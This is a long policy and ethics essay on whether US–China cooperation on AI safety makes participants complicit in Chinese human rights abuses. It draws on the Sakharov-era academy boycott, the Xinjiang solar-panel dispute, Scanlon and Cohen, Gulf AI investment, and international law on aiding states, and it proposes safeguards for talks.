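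The US National Academy of Sciences had run an exchange programme with the Soviet academy since 1959. Its council suspended joint seminars, workshops and new projects for six months, according to *Nature*'s *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union*. The first event affected was a conference on lasers. The academy later extended the suspension.

Some scientists wanted to keep limited contact, and Physics Today (1980) set out their reasons. They argued that a boycott would punish Soviet scientists who had nothing to do with the exile, and that the exchanges would be hard to rebuild. Visitors to the Soviet Union could also meet dissidents and see how Soviet research worked. The academy's president, Philip Handler, had some sympathy with this side. In *Statement by Philip Handler* (1980), delivered at a conference in Madrid, he called it "a deep irony" that governments had to discuss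 scientific cooperation at all, because science is pointless without communication.

Yet the academy was also opening a new channel. *US and Soviet Academies of Science*, published by the Bukovsky Archive in 2016, shows that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved preliminary talks between the two academies in January 1981 on international security and arms limitation. The committee also told the Soviet academy to submit proposals for its delegates' instructions. The Americans were therefore dealing indirectly with the leadership that had exiled Sakharov. The two groups began meeting in June 1981, and by early 1983 they were discussing a ban on anti-satellite weapons, according to Physics Today.

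#### What Sakharov wanted

Sakharov addressed the question in an open letter to the American physicist Sidney Drell, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983. He wrote that reducing the danger of nuclear annihilation had absolute priority over everything else. Sakharov, who was a victim of the persecution, therefore agreed with the academy that talks about nuclear war should continue.

But Sakharov didn't think that putting the prevention of nuclear war first required silence about repression. He had argued in his 1975 Nobel lecture that disarmament and international security depend on open societies, where people can learn what their governments are doing. His letter to Drell criticised Soviet military policy, and four members of the Soviet academy attacked the letter in the newspaper *Izvestia*. Sakharov also spoke only for himself. Orlov or Shcharansky might have ranked the two causes differently,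 and neither could easily give an opinion from a camp.

As far as anyone knows, the arms control meetings gave the Soviet police nothing they could use against Sakharov. They may have lent the Soviet Academy of Sciences some respectability, though the academy never expelled him. The meetings' benefit is also hard to measure. The National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) notes that Soviet academics later became important participants in official disarmament talks and offered practical ways to reduce the nuclear threat. Years of conversation with American specialists may have prepared some of them for this work, but they also learned from others and had other reasons to do it.

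Shcharansky left in a prisoner exchange in February 1986 and Orlov followed in October. In December Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov to tell him he could return to Moscow. These releases came seven or eight years after the boycott began, under a new leader who wanted better relations with the West. The boycott hadn't been enough to free the men under Leonid Brezhnev, but it kept their names in front of Soviet officials who cared about access to Western science, and it may have made releasing them more attractive.

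Both the boycott and the talks were reasonable. The academy could withhold the benefit of laser seminars without making nuclear war more likely, but it could not end the arms control talks without raising that risk.

### John Kerry and the solar panels

In 2021 John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, needed an agreement with China, which emits more greenhouse gas than any other country. Its Xinjiang region then produced about 45 percent of the world's polysilicon for solar panels, and there was strong evidence that some factories there used forced labour. Econbrowser's *Trade Sanctions on Use of Forced Labor in China* (2021) describes labour schemes in which Uyghurs who refuse a job risk detention, while those who accept remain under surveillance and must attend political classes at night.

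Kerry told Congress that some solar panels from Xinjiang were believed to be products of forced labour, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Warns Kerry CCP Human Rights Abuses Cannot be Compartmentalized*. In September a Bloomberg interviewer asked him how he could justify working with China on climate despite its treatment of the Uyghurs. Nightingale's *Biden 'climate czar' John Kerry says administration's lack of focus* quotes his reply that "life is always full of tough choices in the relationship between nations". He added that protecting the planet came first.

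At the climate summit in Glasgow in November, a reporter asked about the panels again. Kerry said the Americans had been honest with China about their differences, "but that's not my lane here", and that his job was "to be the climate guy". Many critics quoted only the remark about his lane, though the Daily Caller News Foundation, which opposed his policies, printed the fuller answer.

An envoy negotiating about methane can fairly defend leaving Xinjiang to other officials, as long as somebody is pressing Beijing on it. That defence is weak for solar panels, because climate policy encouraged Americans to buy them. The forced labour used to make them was therefore a result of climate policy as well as a dispute for another department.

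Chinese leaders also repeatedly linked climate to American pressure on human rights during Kerry's September visit, and complained specifically about sanctions on the solar industry, according to MarketBeat's *Advocates fear US weighing climate vs. human rights on China* (2021). Nury Turkel, a Uyghur advocate who was vice chairman of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, warned that toning down the criticism would be "disastrous in the long term". Greve argued in *The Hill* that ignoring the persecution would undermine both causes (*Human rights must not be forgotten amid China's empty climate change promises*, 2021). But in July, more than 40 progressive groups had urged Biden to stop demonising China, saying that it put climate cooperation at risk.

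#### The import law

Washington had already imposed heavy tariffs on Chinese solar panels to protect American manufacturers. CSIS's *A Dark Spot for the Solar Energy Industry* puts the combined rate on some panels at up to 239 percent. In June 2021 the government banned solar material from one Chinese company because of forced labour. In July the Senate passed a much broader bill without opposition. Rubio and Smith (2021), two Republican members of Congress who sponsored it, complained to Biden about press reports that his administration was interfering with the bill and that Kerry had forcefully debated other officials over how hard to press Beijing.

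Biden signed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in December 2021, and it took effect the following June. American customs officers now presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour, and importers have to prove otherwise to bring it in. Officers have stopped thousands of shipments, many of them electronics such as solar panels.

The law provides a rough test of the supposed trade-off. Kerry and his Chinese counterpart announced a joint climate declaration in Glasgow in November 2021, while the bill was before Congress. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and not when Biden signed the law or when it took effect. The talks resumed later that year. So the fear that action on forced labour would end climate cooperation turned out to be exaggerated, though Beijing might have agreed to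 more without the law.

The benefit to Uyghur workers is much less certain. Some manufacturers responded by using polysilicon from outside Xinjiang in panels for America and selling the rest of their panels elsewhere. American buyers then contribute less to the abuse, but a worker in Xinjiang may notice no difference. Outsiders can't interview workers there freely, so nobody has been able to establish whether the law has got anyone out of a labour scheme.

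### When did cooperation feed the abuse, and did leaving help?

These five cases can show how harm came about where it did, but not how often cooperation with an abusive government makes its abuses worse. All of them caused public arguments, and someone who chose five quiet vaccination programmes would get a very different picture. Campaigners also supplied many of the facts, and they look hardest where they expect to find harm.

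In four of these cases, the abusers received something they could use in the abuse itself: prisoners to interrogate at Guantánamo, food and wages in the camps, equipment for the Iranian police, and income from the solar factories. The participants didn't need to share the abusers' aims for this to happen, and most plainly didn't. The arms control meetings gave the Soviet government nothing comparable, although it was as closely involved as any of the others. An AI incident hotline resembles those meetings, while giving software for monitoring AI agents to Chinese police would be more like supplying Iran's drug police with scanners.

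The benefits varied as much as the harms. Treating cholera involved cooperating with the organisers of the Rwandan genocide, who were at least as bad as any government in the other cases, but it saved many lives that nobody else was in a position to save. Opening Guantánamo to Chinese interrogators had no benefit that anyone has been able to identify. Judging these two cases only by the partner's character would miss most of the difference between them.

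Iran is the case where leaving is most likely to have helped. The donors provided money that the drug police wanted, several of them left for the same stated reason, and Iran could meet their objection by changing one law. MSF France had much less influence in the camps, because it was one of about 80 organisations around Goma and the killers could not have satisfied it without giving up control. At Guantánamo, the interrogations were over by the time the public knew about them, so there was nothing left to withdraw.

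Even in Iran the benefit was fragile. The Europeans could not control what happened after their funding ended, and neither they nor the UN could stop Japan from paying instead. A government that leaves a joint project in protest may therefore reduce its own complicity without protecting anyone for long. Leaving is sometimes still worthwhile. Denmark had no obligation to buy scanners for Iran's police, and it had good reason to stop whether or not that prevented any executions.

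## Who may accept the cost, and is the objection applied evenly?

A lower risk of extinction would benefit a prisoner in Xinjiang as much as a senator in Washington. But if American officials keep quiet about the detentions to protect the AI talks, only the prisoner is harmed. An official is entitled to risk her own reputation by working with Beijing, but it is much less clear that she is entitled to give up someone else's chance of release. Critics of the complicity objection complain of a double standard, because the US government and American AI companies have made far larger deals with Gulf monarchies that jail their opponents.

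### Justifying the cost to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. He rejects the consequentialist method of adding up everyone's gains and losses. Instead, he tests a principle by comparing individuals' objections to it one at a time, so many people's weak objections can't together outweigh one person's strong objection.

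In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. He is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. If the viewers' enjoyment simply adds up, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there until the match ends. Scanlon thinks no audience is large enough, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers.

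Extinction would be far worse for each person than missing a football match, but each person may still benefit only slightly from AI talks. Suppose, as in the earlier example with invented numbers, that the talks lower everyone's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000 and so save an expected 80,000 lives. Suppose also that Beijing insists on silence, which lowers the chance of release by 1 in 1,000 for each of 500,000 prisoners. That means 500 fewer expected releases, so in total the bargain looks excellent.

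Silence looks worse to one of the prisoners, who gives up a 1 in 1,000 chance of freedom for a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping death. That is a good trade only if dying is more than 100 times as bad for him as staying in prison. If it isn't, he has a reasonable objection to the silence. Nobody has a stronger objection to speaking up, since everyone else would lose only the same 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping death.

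Some contractualists would give an objection full weight even if the harm is unlikely. If the talks turned out to prevent extinction, they would have saved people from death, which is worse than more time in prison. Scanlon's book tended toward this view, though he later preferred to judge people's prospects in advance. Ignoring probabilities is awkward here, because even a remote chance of preventing a death would then justify the silence.

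A hotline without a promise of silence is much easier to justify to the prisoner. It gives him the same protection, and the only harm to him comes from any respectability it gives Beijing. If he thinks death is ten times as bad as staying in prison, he should welcome the hotline as long as it lowers his chance of release by less than 1 in 10,000.

### What persecuted groups have said

Scanlon's test concerns what people could reasonably reject, so it doesn't require every prisoner's consent. Still, the people affected may know more than negotiators do about how silence about the abuses harms them. Most prisoners can't speak freely, and very few Uyghur, Tibetan, Hong Kong or Chinese dissident groups seem to have said anything about cooperation on AI safety. None appears to have weighed a global danger against persecution as explicitly as Sakharov did.

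*The Geopolitics of AI* (Passang, 2026) states the objection most directly. Tsering Passang, a Tibetan campaigner in London, wrote it in response to Xi's announcement in July of more than 5,000 AI training programmes, mainly for developing countries. He fears that governments which depend on Chinese technology will become cautious about raising abuses and eventually stop. But he doesn't oppose working with China. He writes that constructive engagement "need not require moral compromise", and that democracies shouldn't treat technology and human rights as entirely separate. His worry applies only weakly to an incident hotline, which wouldn't make any country's economy depend on China.

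Other groups have mostly discussed what AI already does to their communities. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that state-linked organisations, contractors and spyware vendors had used its Claude models to build and run surveillance, some of it aimed at dissidents abroad. Phayul's *Anthropic report reveals China-based AI-enabled surveillance on CTA, ICT and SFT* (2026) names the Tibetan exile administration, the International Campaign for Tibet and Students for a Free Tibet as targets. The Sentinel's *Tibet Group Urges Trump to Press Xi on Panchen Lama’s Release* reports that the International Campaign for Tibet urged Trump to press Xi publicly on Tibet and also brought up the surveillance. The Uyghur Transitional Justice Database's *China’s Growing Global Influence* (2026) warns that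 users of Chinese models may not notice when an answer leaves something out.

The clearest evidence about contact with Beijing is a letter that 30 organisations, led by Chinese Human Rights Defenders, sent to Xi on 16 September, in the weeks before his visit to Washington. The letter, published by the Uyghur Human Rights Project as *An Open Letter to Chinese Communist Party General Secretary Xi Jinping* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The groups asked him to release named prisoners, change repressive laws and promise that his delegation would not retaliate against protesters. They said these steps would reduce criticism of his visit, and offered to meet him. The groups evidently don't think that talking to a persecuting government is wrong in itself, though a meeting about prisoners is easier to defend than one that leaves them out.

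Beijing wants other governments to leave human rights out of talks. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur rights advocate blasts China's 'red lines' warning ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, listed "democracy and human rights" among four red lines in US-China relations. Rebiya Kadeer, a Uyghur leader in exile, replied that raising abuses would give Trump the upper hand and help him achieve his other aims. The World Uyghur Congress also asked Trump to raise them, according to IANS's *Uyghur group calls on Trump to raise issue of human rights abuses* (2026). Before the May summit, more than 20 Hong Kong diaspora and civil society groups had made a similar request, and HRF (2026) joined them.

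Kadeer's claim that criticism helps is hard to prove, but the May summit gives some reason to doubt that criticism ends cooperation. Trump said he had raised the cases of two prisoners with Xi. *Chinese human rights cases in limbo after Trump-Xi summit* (Fang, 2026) lists the pastor Ezra Jin Mingri and the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai among the cases discussed. The two governments still agreed to hold talks on AI safety. Their official statements left out human rights, according to *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (IANS, 2026). Beijing may therefore object less to private requests than to public criticism.

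Uyghur and Tibetan groups said much more about climate policy, in response to the July 2021 letter in which progressive groups urged Biden to stop demonising China. The journalist Nithin Coca reported in *Foreign Policy* that the letter didn't mention Xinjiang, Tibet or Hong Kong. Omer Kanat, director of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, felt its signatories were "sacrificing Uyghurs" to bring China to the table. Pema Doma of Students for a Free Tibet thought that many had signed out of ignorance but that the organisers knew what they were doing. Their complaint is close to Scanlon's, because the signatories had decided what other people should give up.

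Greve, a colleague of Kanat's, called the supposed trade-off a "false choice". Xinjiang's solar factories ran on cheap coal power, so she argued that buying their panels harmed both the climate and the workers. If Beijing does make silence a condition of AI talks, there is no such easy way to serve both causes.

These groups also disagree with each other. Kadeer thinks that raising abuses strengthens a negotiator, while Julie Millsap of the Campaign for Uyghurs, quoted in a 2021 Associated Press story, doubted that human rights could work as leverage in climate talks. The East Turkistan Government in Exile goes further, calling "decolonisation" the only way to guarantee Uyghurs' rights and survival, according to Eastern Mirror's *ETGE urges Donald Trump to raise human rights abuses in East Turkistan*. Nobody elected any of these groups to speak for people in Xinjiang. Judging by their statements,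 though, they object much more to silence about abuses than to contact with the Chinese government.

### Money and data centres in the Gulf

On 20 July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. Oladimeji (2025) quotes his message in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*. Amodei estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available there, and wrote that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without it. He accepted that dictators would profit, and said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

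But he wanted the investment to be purely financial, and he still opposed large AI training centres in the region because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of the supply chain. He also recognised that the hope of further investment could give the investors some influence.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, helped lead its funding round in February 2026. OpenAI had taken money from MGX in 2024, and in May 2025 it went beyond Amodei's limit by announcing a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, chairs both MGX and G42. The US government supported the project, and in November 2025 it authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell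 chips.

These governments have committed serious abuses. In July 2024 an Emirati court gave 43 people life sentences in a mass trial of government critics. Saudi Arabia executed more than 300 people that year. UN experts have found credible evidence that the Emirates armed the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia that the US government accused of genocide in January 2025. The Emirati government denies arming the militia.

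By Lepora and Goodin's criteria, a data centre in Abu Dhabi could contribute much more to repression than an incident hotline could, because it provides computing power to a company whose chairman oversees national security, while the hotline provides warnings about accidents. China's mass detention affects far more people than the Emirates' trials do, but that difference matters less if the Emirates are also arming a militia accused of genocide. Anyone who thinks the hotline makes its staff complicit should therefore worry about the data centre too.

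Supporters of the Gulf deals can reply that the Emirates are a partner, while China is a rival that might use AI to dominate democracies, as Amodei fears. This is a strategic reason to sell chips to the Emirates and not to China, but it doesn't make the Emirati prisoners' treatment less wrong or reduce how much the deals help their government.

Amodei doesn't object to cooperating with China on grounds of complicity, so taking Gulf money doesn't make him inconsistent on that point. But he accepts in his memo that a good enough purpose can justify enriching dictators. If raising capital for a company can be such a purpose, preventing extinction can surely justify exchanging warnings with Beijing.

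### Who has the right to condemn?

In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen asked how a condemnation can be objectionable even if the act deserves it. His example was an Israeli ambassador who said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen didn't dispute this, but he questioned whether a spokesman for Israel was in a position to condemn Palestinian terrorism, given how many civilians Israeli forces had killed. He thought Palestinian leaders would face a similar challenge if they condemned Israel.

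The essay's Spanish translation, *Tirar la primera piedra* (Cohen, 2007), describes three ways to answer an accusation. The accused can deny the act, justify or excuse it, or challenge the critic's standing, meaning the right to condemn. Challenging the critic's standing doesn't require disputing the truth of the accusation. A person can sensibly say, "What she did was wrong, but I'm in no position to criticise her."

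Cohen discussed two ways to lose the standing to condemn an act. One is to have done something similar or worse, which invites the reply "Look who's talking!" The other is to share responsibility for the act itself. If someone willingly gave a bank robber the combination to the safe and then condemns the robbery, the robber can reply "You're involved in it yourself". Neither reply works against an innocent third party, who can condemn both the robber and the accomplice.

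A critic who has lost standing need not always keep quiet. Cohen thought that a critic without standing should condemn anyway if doing so would save children. He also allowed that being involved in a wrong might give someone a duty to condemn it, even though the same involvement takes away their right to.

O'Brien and Whelan (2022), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, are more suspicious of the tactic. They argue that people use the charge of hypocrisy to refute what the hypocrite said, when it is little or no evidence against it. The charge also turns a debate about a policy into one about who may speak. The dispute over standing can go on indefinitely, as the response to Cohen shows. A later paper, also called *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen lacked standing too, because his condemnation of the ambassador was ungrounded and driven by anger.

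### What Chinese participants could say

Both of Cohen's replies apply to an American official who condemns China's detentions. "Look who's talking!" could refer to American torture and detention without trial after the attacks of September 2001. "You're involved in it yourself" fits more exactly, because American soldiers at Guantánamo deprived Uyghur prisoners of sleep before Chinese officials questioned them.

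American companies have also been involved in Chinese surveillance. The journalist Geoffrey Cain told the Senate that Thermo Fisher had sold DNA collection equipment to the police in Xinjiang, and that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had trained people who later founded or ran surveillance companies (FAI's *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism* (2023)). In the same testimony, he attacked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for asking China to help shape rules for AI safety. *China’s Technogenocide*, a student report by Cota, Elkins and colleagues published by the Campaign for Uyghurs, describes Chinese customers renting computing power from Amazon and Microsoft for surveillance models. When the Associated Press reported on American technology firms' ties to Chinese surveillance, the president of the International Campaign for Tibet said the group was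 "shocked and dismayed" (*ICT statement on AP reporting* (2025)).

The misuse of Claude is a weaker example because Anthropic didn't choose to help the people spying on Tibetans, and it stopped the operations it found. A company that sells equipment to the police, by contrast, knows who its customer is.

A Chinese scientist deciding whether to join a committee with American officials could also apply the complicity objection to Washington. She might cite Guantánamo, or the weapons that the United States supplied for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen and Israel's war in Gaza. Her answer should depend on what the committee does, just as an American's should. A hotline would contribute almost nothing to these wrongs. She would have more reason to refuse if the project involved monitoring software that American intelligence agencies could use on people abroad.

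The Chinese scientist can safely criticise only the American government, while her American colleague can criticise both. The Chinese government publishes a yearly report on human rights violations in the United States, and a delegate could quote it whenever someone mentioned Xinjiang. Some of it would be true, and it might embarrass the American side, but it would be no reason to think the detentions acceptable.

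### What survives the charge of selectivity

The factual parts of the complicity objection don't depend on whether critics apply it consistently. If a tool for monitoring AI agents would help Chinese police search people's messages, it would do so no matter how many data centres American companies build in Abu Dhabi. The objection to handing it over still stands, and it also applies to handing similar tools to the Emirati police.

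Consistency doesn't require equal attention to every abuse. A Uyghur group with a small staff can reasonably campaign about Xinjiang and leave Sudan to others, but it can't rely on a principle about China that it would reject for other governments. American politicians who support the Gulf deals but call any meeting with Chinese scientists complicity have this problem unless they can name a relevant difference. The difference they mention most often is rivalry with China, which belongs to a different objection.

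The weakest version of the objection is that nobody should cooperate with a persecuting government on anything. Applied evenly, it would forbid the Gulf deals and probably much of Western diplomacy. It might also forbid Chinese scientists from working with Washington. Some pacifists and human rights campaigners may accept all of that, and their position is at least consistent. But most people who raise the objection against China don't seem to want those results, which suggests they hold a narrower principle about particular kinds of help.

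Neither of Cohen's replies weakens the victims' own complaint. A woman whose brother is in a camp didn't sell equipment to the police or run Guantánamo. If American officials trade away a chance of helping him, she can object to both governments.

Those officials can still help Rahile Dawut, a Uyghur anthropologist serving a life sentence, without claiming any right to condemn. Thirty organisations asked Xi to release her. An American delegate can ask where she is being held and when she will be freed, and these questions are just as reasonable when the country asking them has a bad record of its own.

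## What conditions would reduce complicity?

Governments already have rules about helping other governments that commit abuses. International law makes a state responsible for some kinds of help, and the UN, the United States and Britain screen the assistance they give to foreign police and soldiers. Officials could borrow from these rules when designing cooperation on AI. But the law covers much less than the complicity objection does, and screening has a mixed record.

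### Article 16

The general rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of independent legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but Article 16 now has the status of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, a guide for governments, divides it into four conditions:

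- One state gives another aid or assistance.
- The assistance has a close enough link to a wrongful act by the recipient.
- The assisting state has the necessary knowledge or intent.
- The act would also be unlawful if the assisting state did it.

Under Article 16, assistance can mean weapons, money, intelligence or the use of an airbase. It doesn't normally include approving of another state's conduct in a political forum, or failing to criticise it. Article 16 therefore covers contribution but not most of what critics say about legitimation and silence, such as the objections that a negotiator keeps quiet about Xinjiang or that an official's presence makes Beijing look respectable.

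The assistance doesn't have to be essential to the wrong. The Commission's commentary says that a significant contribution is enough, though another passage mentions help that contributed "only to a minor degree". Moynihan favours requiring a significant contribution and gives two examples. Letting another state's aircraft refuel at a base on the way to an illegal attack is significant, but donating ten jeeps for traffic policing probably isn't, even if this frees other jeeps for abuses against a rebel group. An incident hotline is more remote from the detentions in Xinjiang than the donated jeeps are from the abuses against the rebels, while monitoring software that the police install is more like the refuelling.

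The last condition protects states from liability under treaties they never joined. It would not rule out liability in a torture case between the United States and China, because both are parties to the UN Convention against Torture. A state that breaches Article 16 is responsible only for its own assistance, so it would owe the victims little if its help made little difference.

### Does the helper have to want the wrong?

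Article 16 requires the assisting state to have "knowledge of the circumstances" of the wrongful act. The commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the act. Lawyers therefore argue about whether knowledge is enough to make a state complicit or whether intent is also required, much as they did about the defendant in *People v. Beeman*, who told two burglars about his sister-in-law's home.

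Whether complicity requires intent is at issue in Nicaragua's case against Germany over arms exports to Israel. In a pleading published by the German Foreign Office, Germany argues that customary law requires both knowledge and intent to facilitate the wrong, and that Nicaragua has no evidence of such intent. Nicaragua told the International Court of Justice in September that Germany should have been aware of a "serious risk" (Reuters, 2026), which is much easier to prove than intent. The hearings that month concerned only Germany's preliminary objections (Law for Palestine, *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ*, 2026).

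Some lawyers favour a broader rule than Article 16, and the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) require only that the helper knew or should have known. The Netherlands proposed similar wording for Article 16, but Moynihan reports that the Commission didn't take it up. This makes it hard to argue that carelessness is enough under the existing rule. Nolte and Aust warned in 2009 that a broad rule would oblige states to keep scrutinising even their neutral dealings with each other.

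Requiring intent seems too strict a test of complicity for governments, as it did for the supplier of cameras to a detention camp. Many commentators accept actual knowledge or near-certainty that the help will contribute to abuse. This is a reasonable middle position, but it perversely makes a government that never asks how a partner uses its help less likely to be judged complicit than one that investigates. Screening rules can correct this by requiring officials to ask.

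No version of the test would make an exchange of warnings about AI accidents unlawful. A government that kept supplying monitoring software after learning that police were using it to find people to detain would probably be liable if the test requires only knowledge, but might not be if it requires intent.

### Bosnia v. Serbia

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Serbia had supported those forces with money, weapons and political backing. The International Court of Justice (2007) had little doubt that the killers used resources from this support, but ruled by 11 votes to 4 that Serbia was not complicit in the genocide.

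The Court saw no substantive difference between complicity in genocide and assistance under Article 16. It held that an accomplice must at least be aware of the principal wrongdoer's intent to destroy the group. Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the killings only shortly before they began, and carried out most of them within four days. Nobody had conclusively shown that the authorities in Belgrade learned of the decision when the commanders made it.

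The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) states the test more loosely than the judgment itself. The summary, which isn't an official document, says the helper "was aware or should have been aware" of the perpetrator's intent, while the judgment says only "was aware". The Court also left open whether an accomplice must share that intent. In *Declaration of Judge Keith* (2007), Keith wrote that knowledge of the intent is enough, and found Serbia complicit. Bennouna agreed in *Declaration of Judge Bennouna*, reasoning that requiring the same intent would turn an accomplice into a joint perpetrator.

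The Court did hold, by 12 votes to 3, that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide. Serbia could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk of genocide, had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did nothing. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, and it can't excuse itself by proving that they would have failed. The duty is more demanding for a state with close political or other links to the perpetrators.

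The duty to prevent genocide may matter more for a promise of silence than Article 16 does. In January 2021 the US government declared that China was committing genocide against the Uyghurs, although the UN human rights office didn't use that word in its assessment. If the declaration was right, governments with influence in Beijing had a duty to use that influence, and a government that had promised silence would have given up one of the easiest ways to do so. The International Court of Justice is very unlikely to rule on this, because the United States and China both refused to accept its jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention.

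### Article 41

Article 41 applies to gross or systematic breaches of the most basic rules, such as the bans on torture, slavery and crimes against humanity. It requires states to cooperate by lawful means to end such a breach, though the Commission doubted whether existing law contained that duty. They also must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it. The article does not separately require that a state know of the breach, since a state could hardly fail to notice one on this scale.

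The UN human rights office warned that the detentions in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. If they do, a joint statement accepting them as lawful counter-terrorism would breach Article 41, but ordinary cooperation on other subjects would not. In 1971 the International Court of Justice told states not to recognise South Africa's illegal rule over Namibia. It added that non-recognition shouldn't deprive Namibians of the benefits of international cooperation, and that even South Africa's registration of births and marriages there should remain valid. A warning about a runaway AI system would protect people in Xinjiang as well as their government, so the Court's reasoning supports giving one.

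### Screening help before giving it

The United Nations' *Human rights due diligence policy* (2013) binds every UN body that supports police, soldiers, intelligence services or the officials who run them. It works in this order:

1. Before giving support, the UN body assesses the recipient's record, whether it punishes offenders, and whether anyone could monitor how it uses the support. The assessment also covers how giving or withholding support would affect the UN's influence.
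2. If there are substantial grounds for believing that a real risk of grave violations remains, the UN body must refuse.
3. If it goes ahead, it explains the rules to the recipient in writing.
4. It monitors the recipient's conduct.
5. If it receives reliable evidence of grave violations, it asks the authorities to stop them.
6. If the violations continue, it suspends or withdraws support.

Under the United Nations' human rights due diligence policy, training and technical cooperation count as support when they strengthen a security force, even if they reach it through a partner organisation. Mediation and medical evacuation don't count. The UN's *Guidance note on human rights due diligence policy* (2015) suggests a framework for applying the policy in each country.

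The American system vets individual units. Two statutes named after Senator Patrick Leahy, one for the State Department and one for the Defense Department, forbid aid to a foreign security unit if there is credible information that it has committed a gross human rights violation, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. Embassy staff check their records on the unit and its commander, and officials in Washington then run a second check. A unit that fails gets no aid until its government takes adequate steps to deal with the abuse, such as bringing those responsible to justice. The Defense Department statute has an exception for disaster relief and a waiver for extraordinary circumstances. Neither statute covers weapons that a government buys with its own money.

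Under Britain's guidance on overseas security and justice assistance, first published in 2011, officials assess each proposed project. They look at the country's human rights record, identify how the help might contribute to abuse, and plan ways to reduce the risk. If they judge that a serious risk remains, the decision goes to ministers, who can still approve the project. If the help might lead to an execution, officials normally seek a written assurance that it won't.

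The British approach would suit AI research best. A Chinese AI institute has probably not committed torture itself, so it could pass a test like Leahy's while writing software for people who commit torture. The British questions would at least make officials think about who will use the software.

### Does screening change conduct?

Nobody seems to have shown, across many countries, that any of these systems makes police or soldiers less abusive, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. *Responsibility of the United Nations During Stabilization Operations* notes that the UN has stopped supporting host governments when their abuses multiplied. In early 2015, its mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo withheld support from an army offensive because the government had chosen two generals accused of serious abuses to lead it. The government kept the generals and went ahead without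 the UN. The UN avoided contributing to whatever the army did but lost influence over the operation.

Indonesia is a more encouraging case. The United States cut ties with Kopassus, the Indonesian special forces, in the late 1990s because of their record of abuse. It restored limited contact in 2010, after Indonesia agreed to remove soldiers convicted of violations. The ban seems to have produced partial reform after about a decade, though rights groups objected that officers facing serious allegations were still serving.

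In the early 2010s, the State Department rejected about 1 percent of the cases it vetted under the Leahy laws, according to its own figures. The test may be weak, or embassies may not propose units that they expect to fail. But the department's treatment of Israel, an important ally, is revealing. In 2024 it said that five Israeli units had committed gross violations, but it eventually decided that all five could keep receiving aid on the grounds that Israel had dealt with the abuses.

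British ministers have also been flexible about conditions. In 2018 the home secretary, Sajid Javid, gave the United States evidence against two suspected members of Islamic State without an assurance that they wouldn't face execution. The Supreme Court later ruled this unlawful, but on data protection grounds. The government also rarely publishes its assessments, so outsiders can't tell how often an assessment stops a project.

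### Safeguards for AI talks

Six safeguards would address most of the concerns behind the complicity objection. The table describes them from the US side, though a Chinese delegation could adopt the same ones.

| Safeguard | Route to complicity it narrows | Main cost | Needs Beijing's agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-fencing by subject | Contribution | Excludes some useful research | Only on the agenda |
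| Screening partner institutions | Contribution | Excludes well-connected experts | No |
| No promise of silence | Silence | Beijing may refuse to talk | No |
| Separate channel for raising abuses | Silence | May become a ritual | Yes |
| Publishing what is shared | Contribution and legitimation | Less candour | Only for joint documents |
| Agreed grounds for leaving | Continued contribution | Loss of contact | Yes |

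Ring-fencing means limiting cooperation to subjects, people and information that give little help to repression. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, recommends something similar. He would have Britain work with Beijing on emergency preparedness and ways to verify safety tests, but not on China's rules for AI-generated content. He also wants Britain to vet technical exchanges in case they improve China's AI. That vetting is for national security, so officials would need to check separately whether the exchanges could help China's police.

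Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States can cooperate on safety without trusting China or sharing its most advanced models. But such a narrow agenda gives up joint work on making models reliably refuse dangerous requests.

Screening partners is difficult. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li points out that China's network for AI safety research includes two agencies with direct government ties, and that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view. Excluding everyone with state ties would remove many of the people who could persuade Beijing to act. A sensible rule would be strict about police contracts when the partners exchange software, and much looser when they compare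 definitions or regulations. Even a partner that passes screening may have to hand over its work under Chinese security law, so screening can't replace limits on what the partners share.

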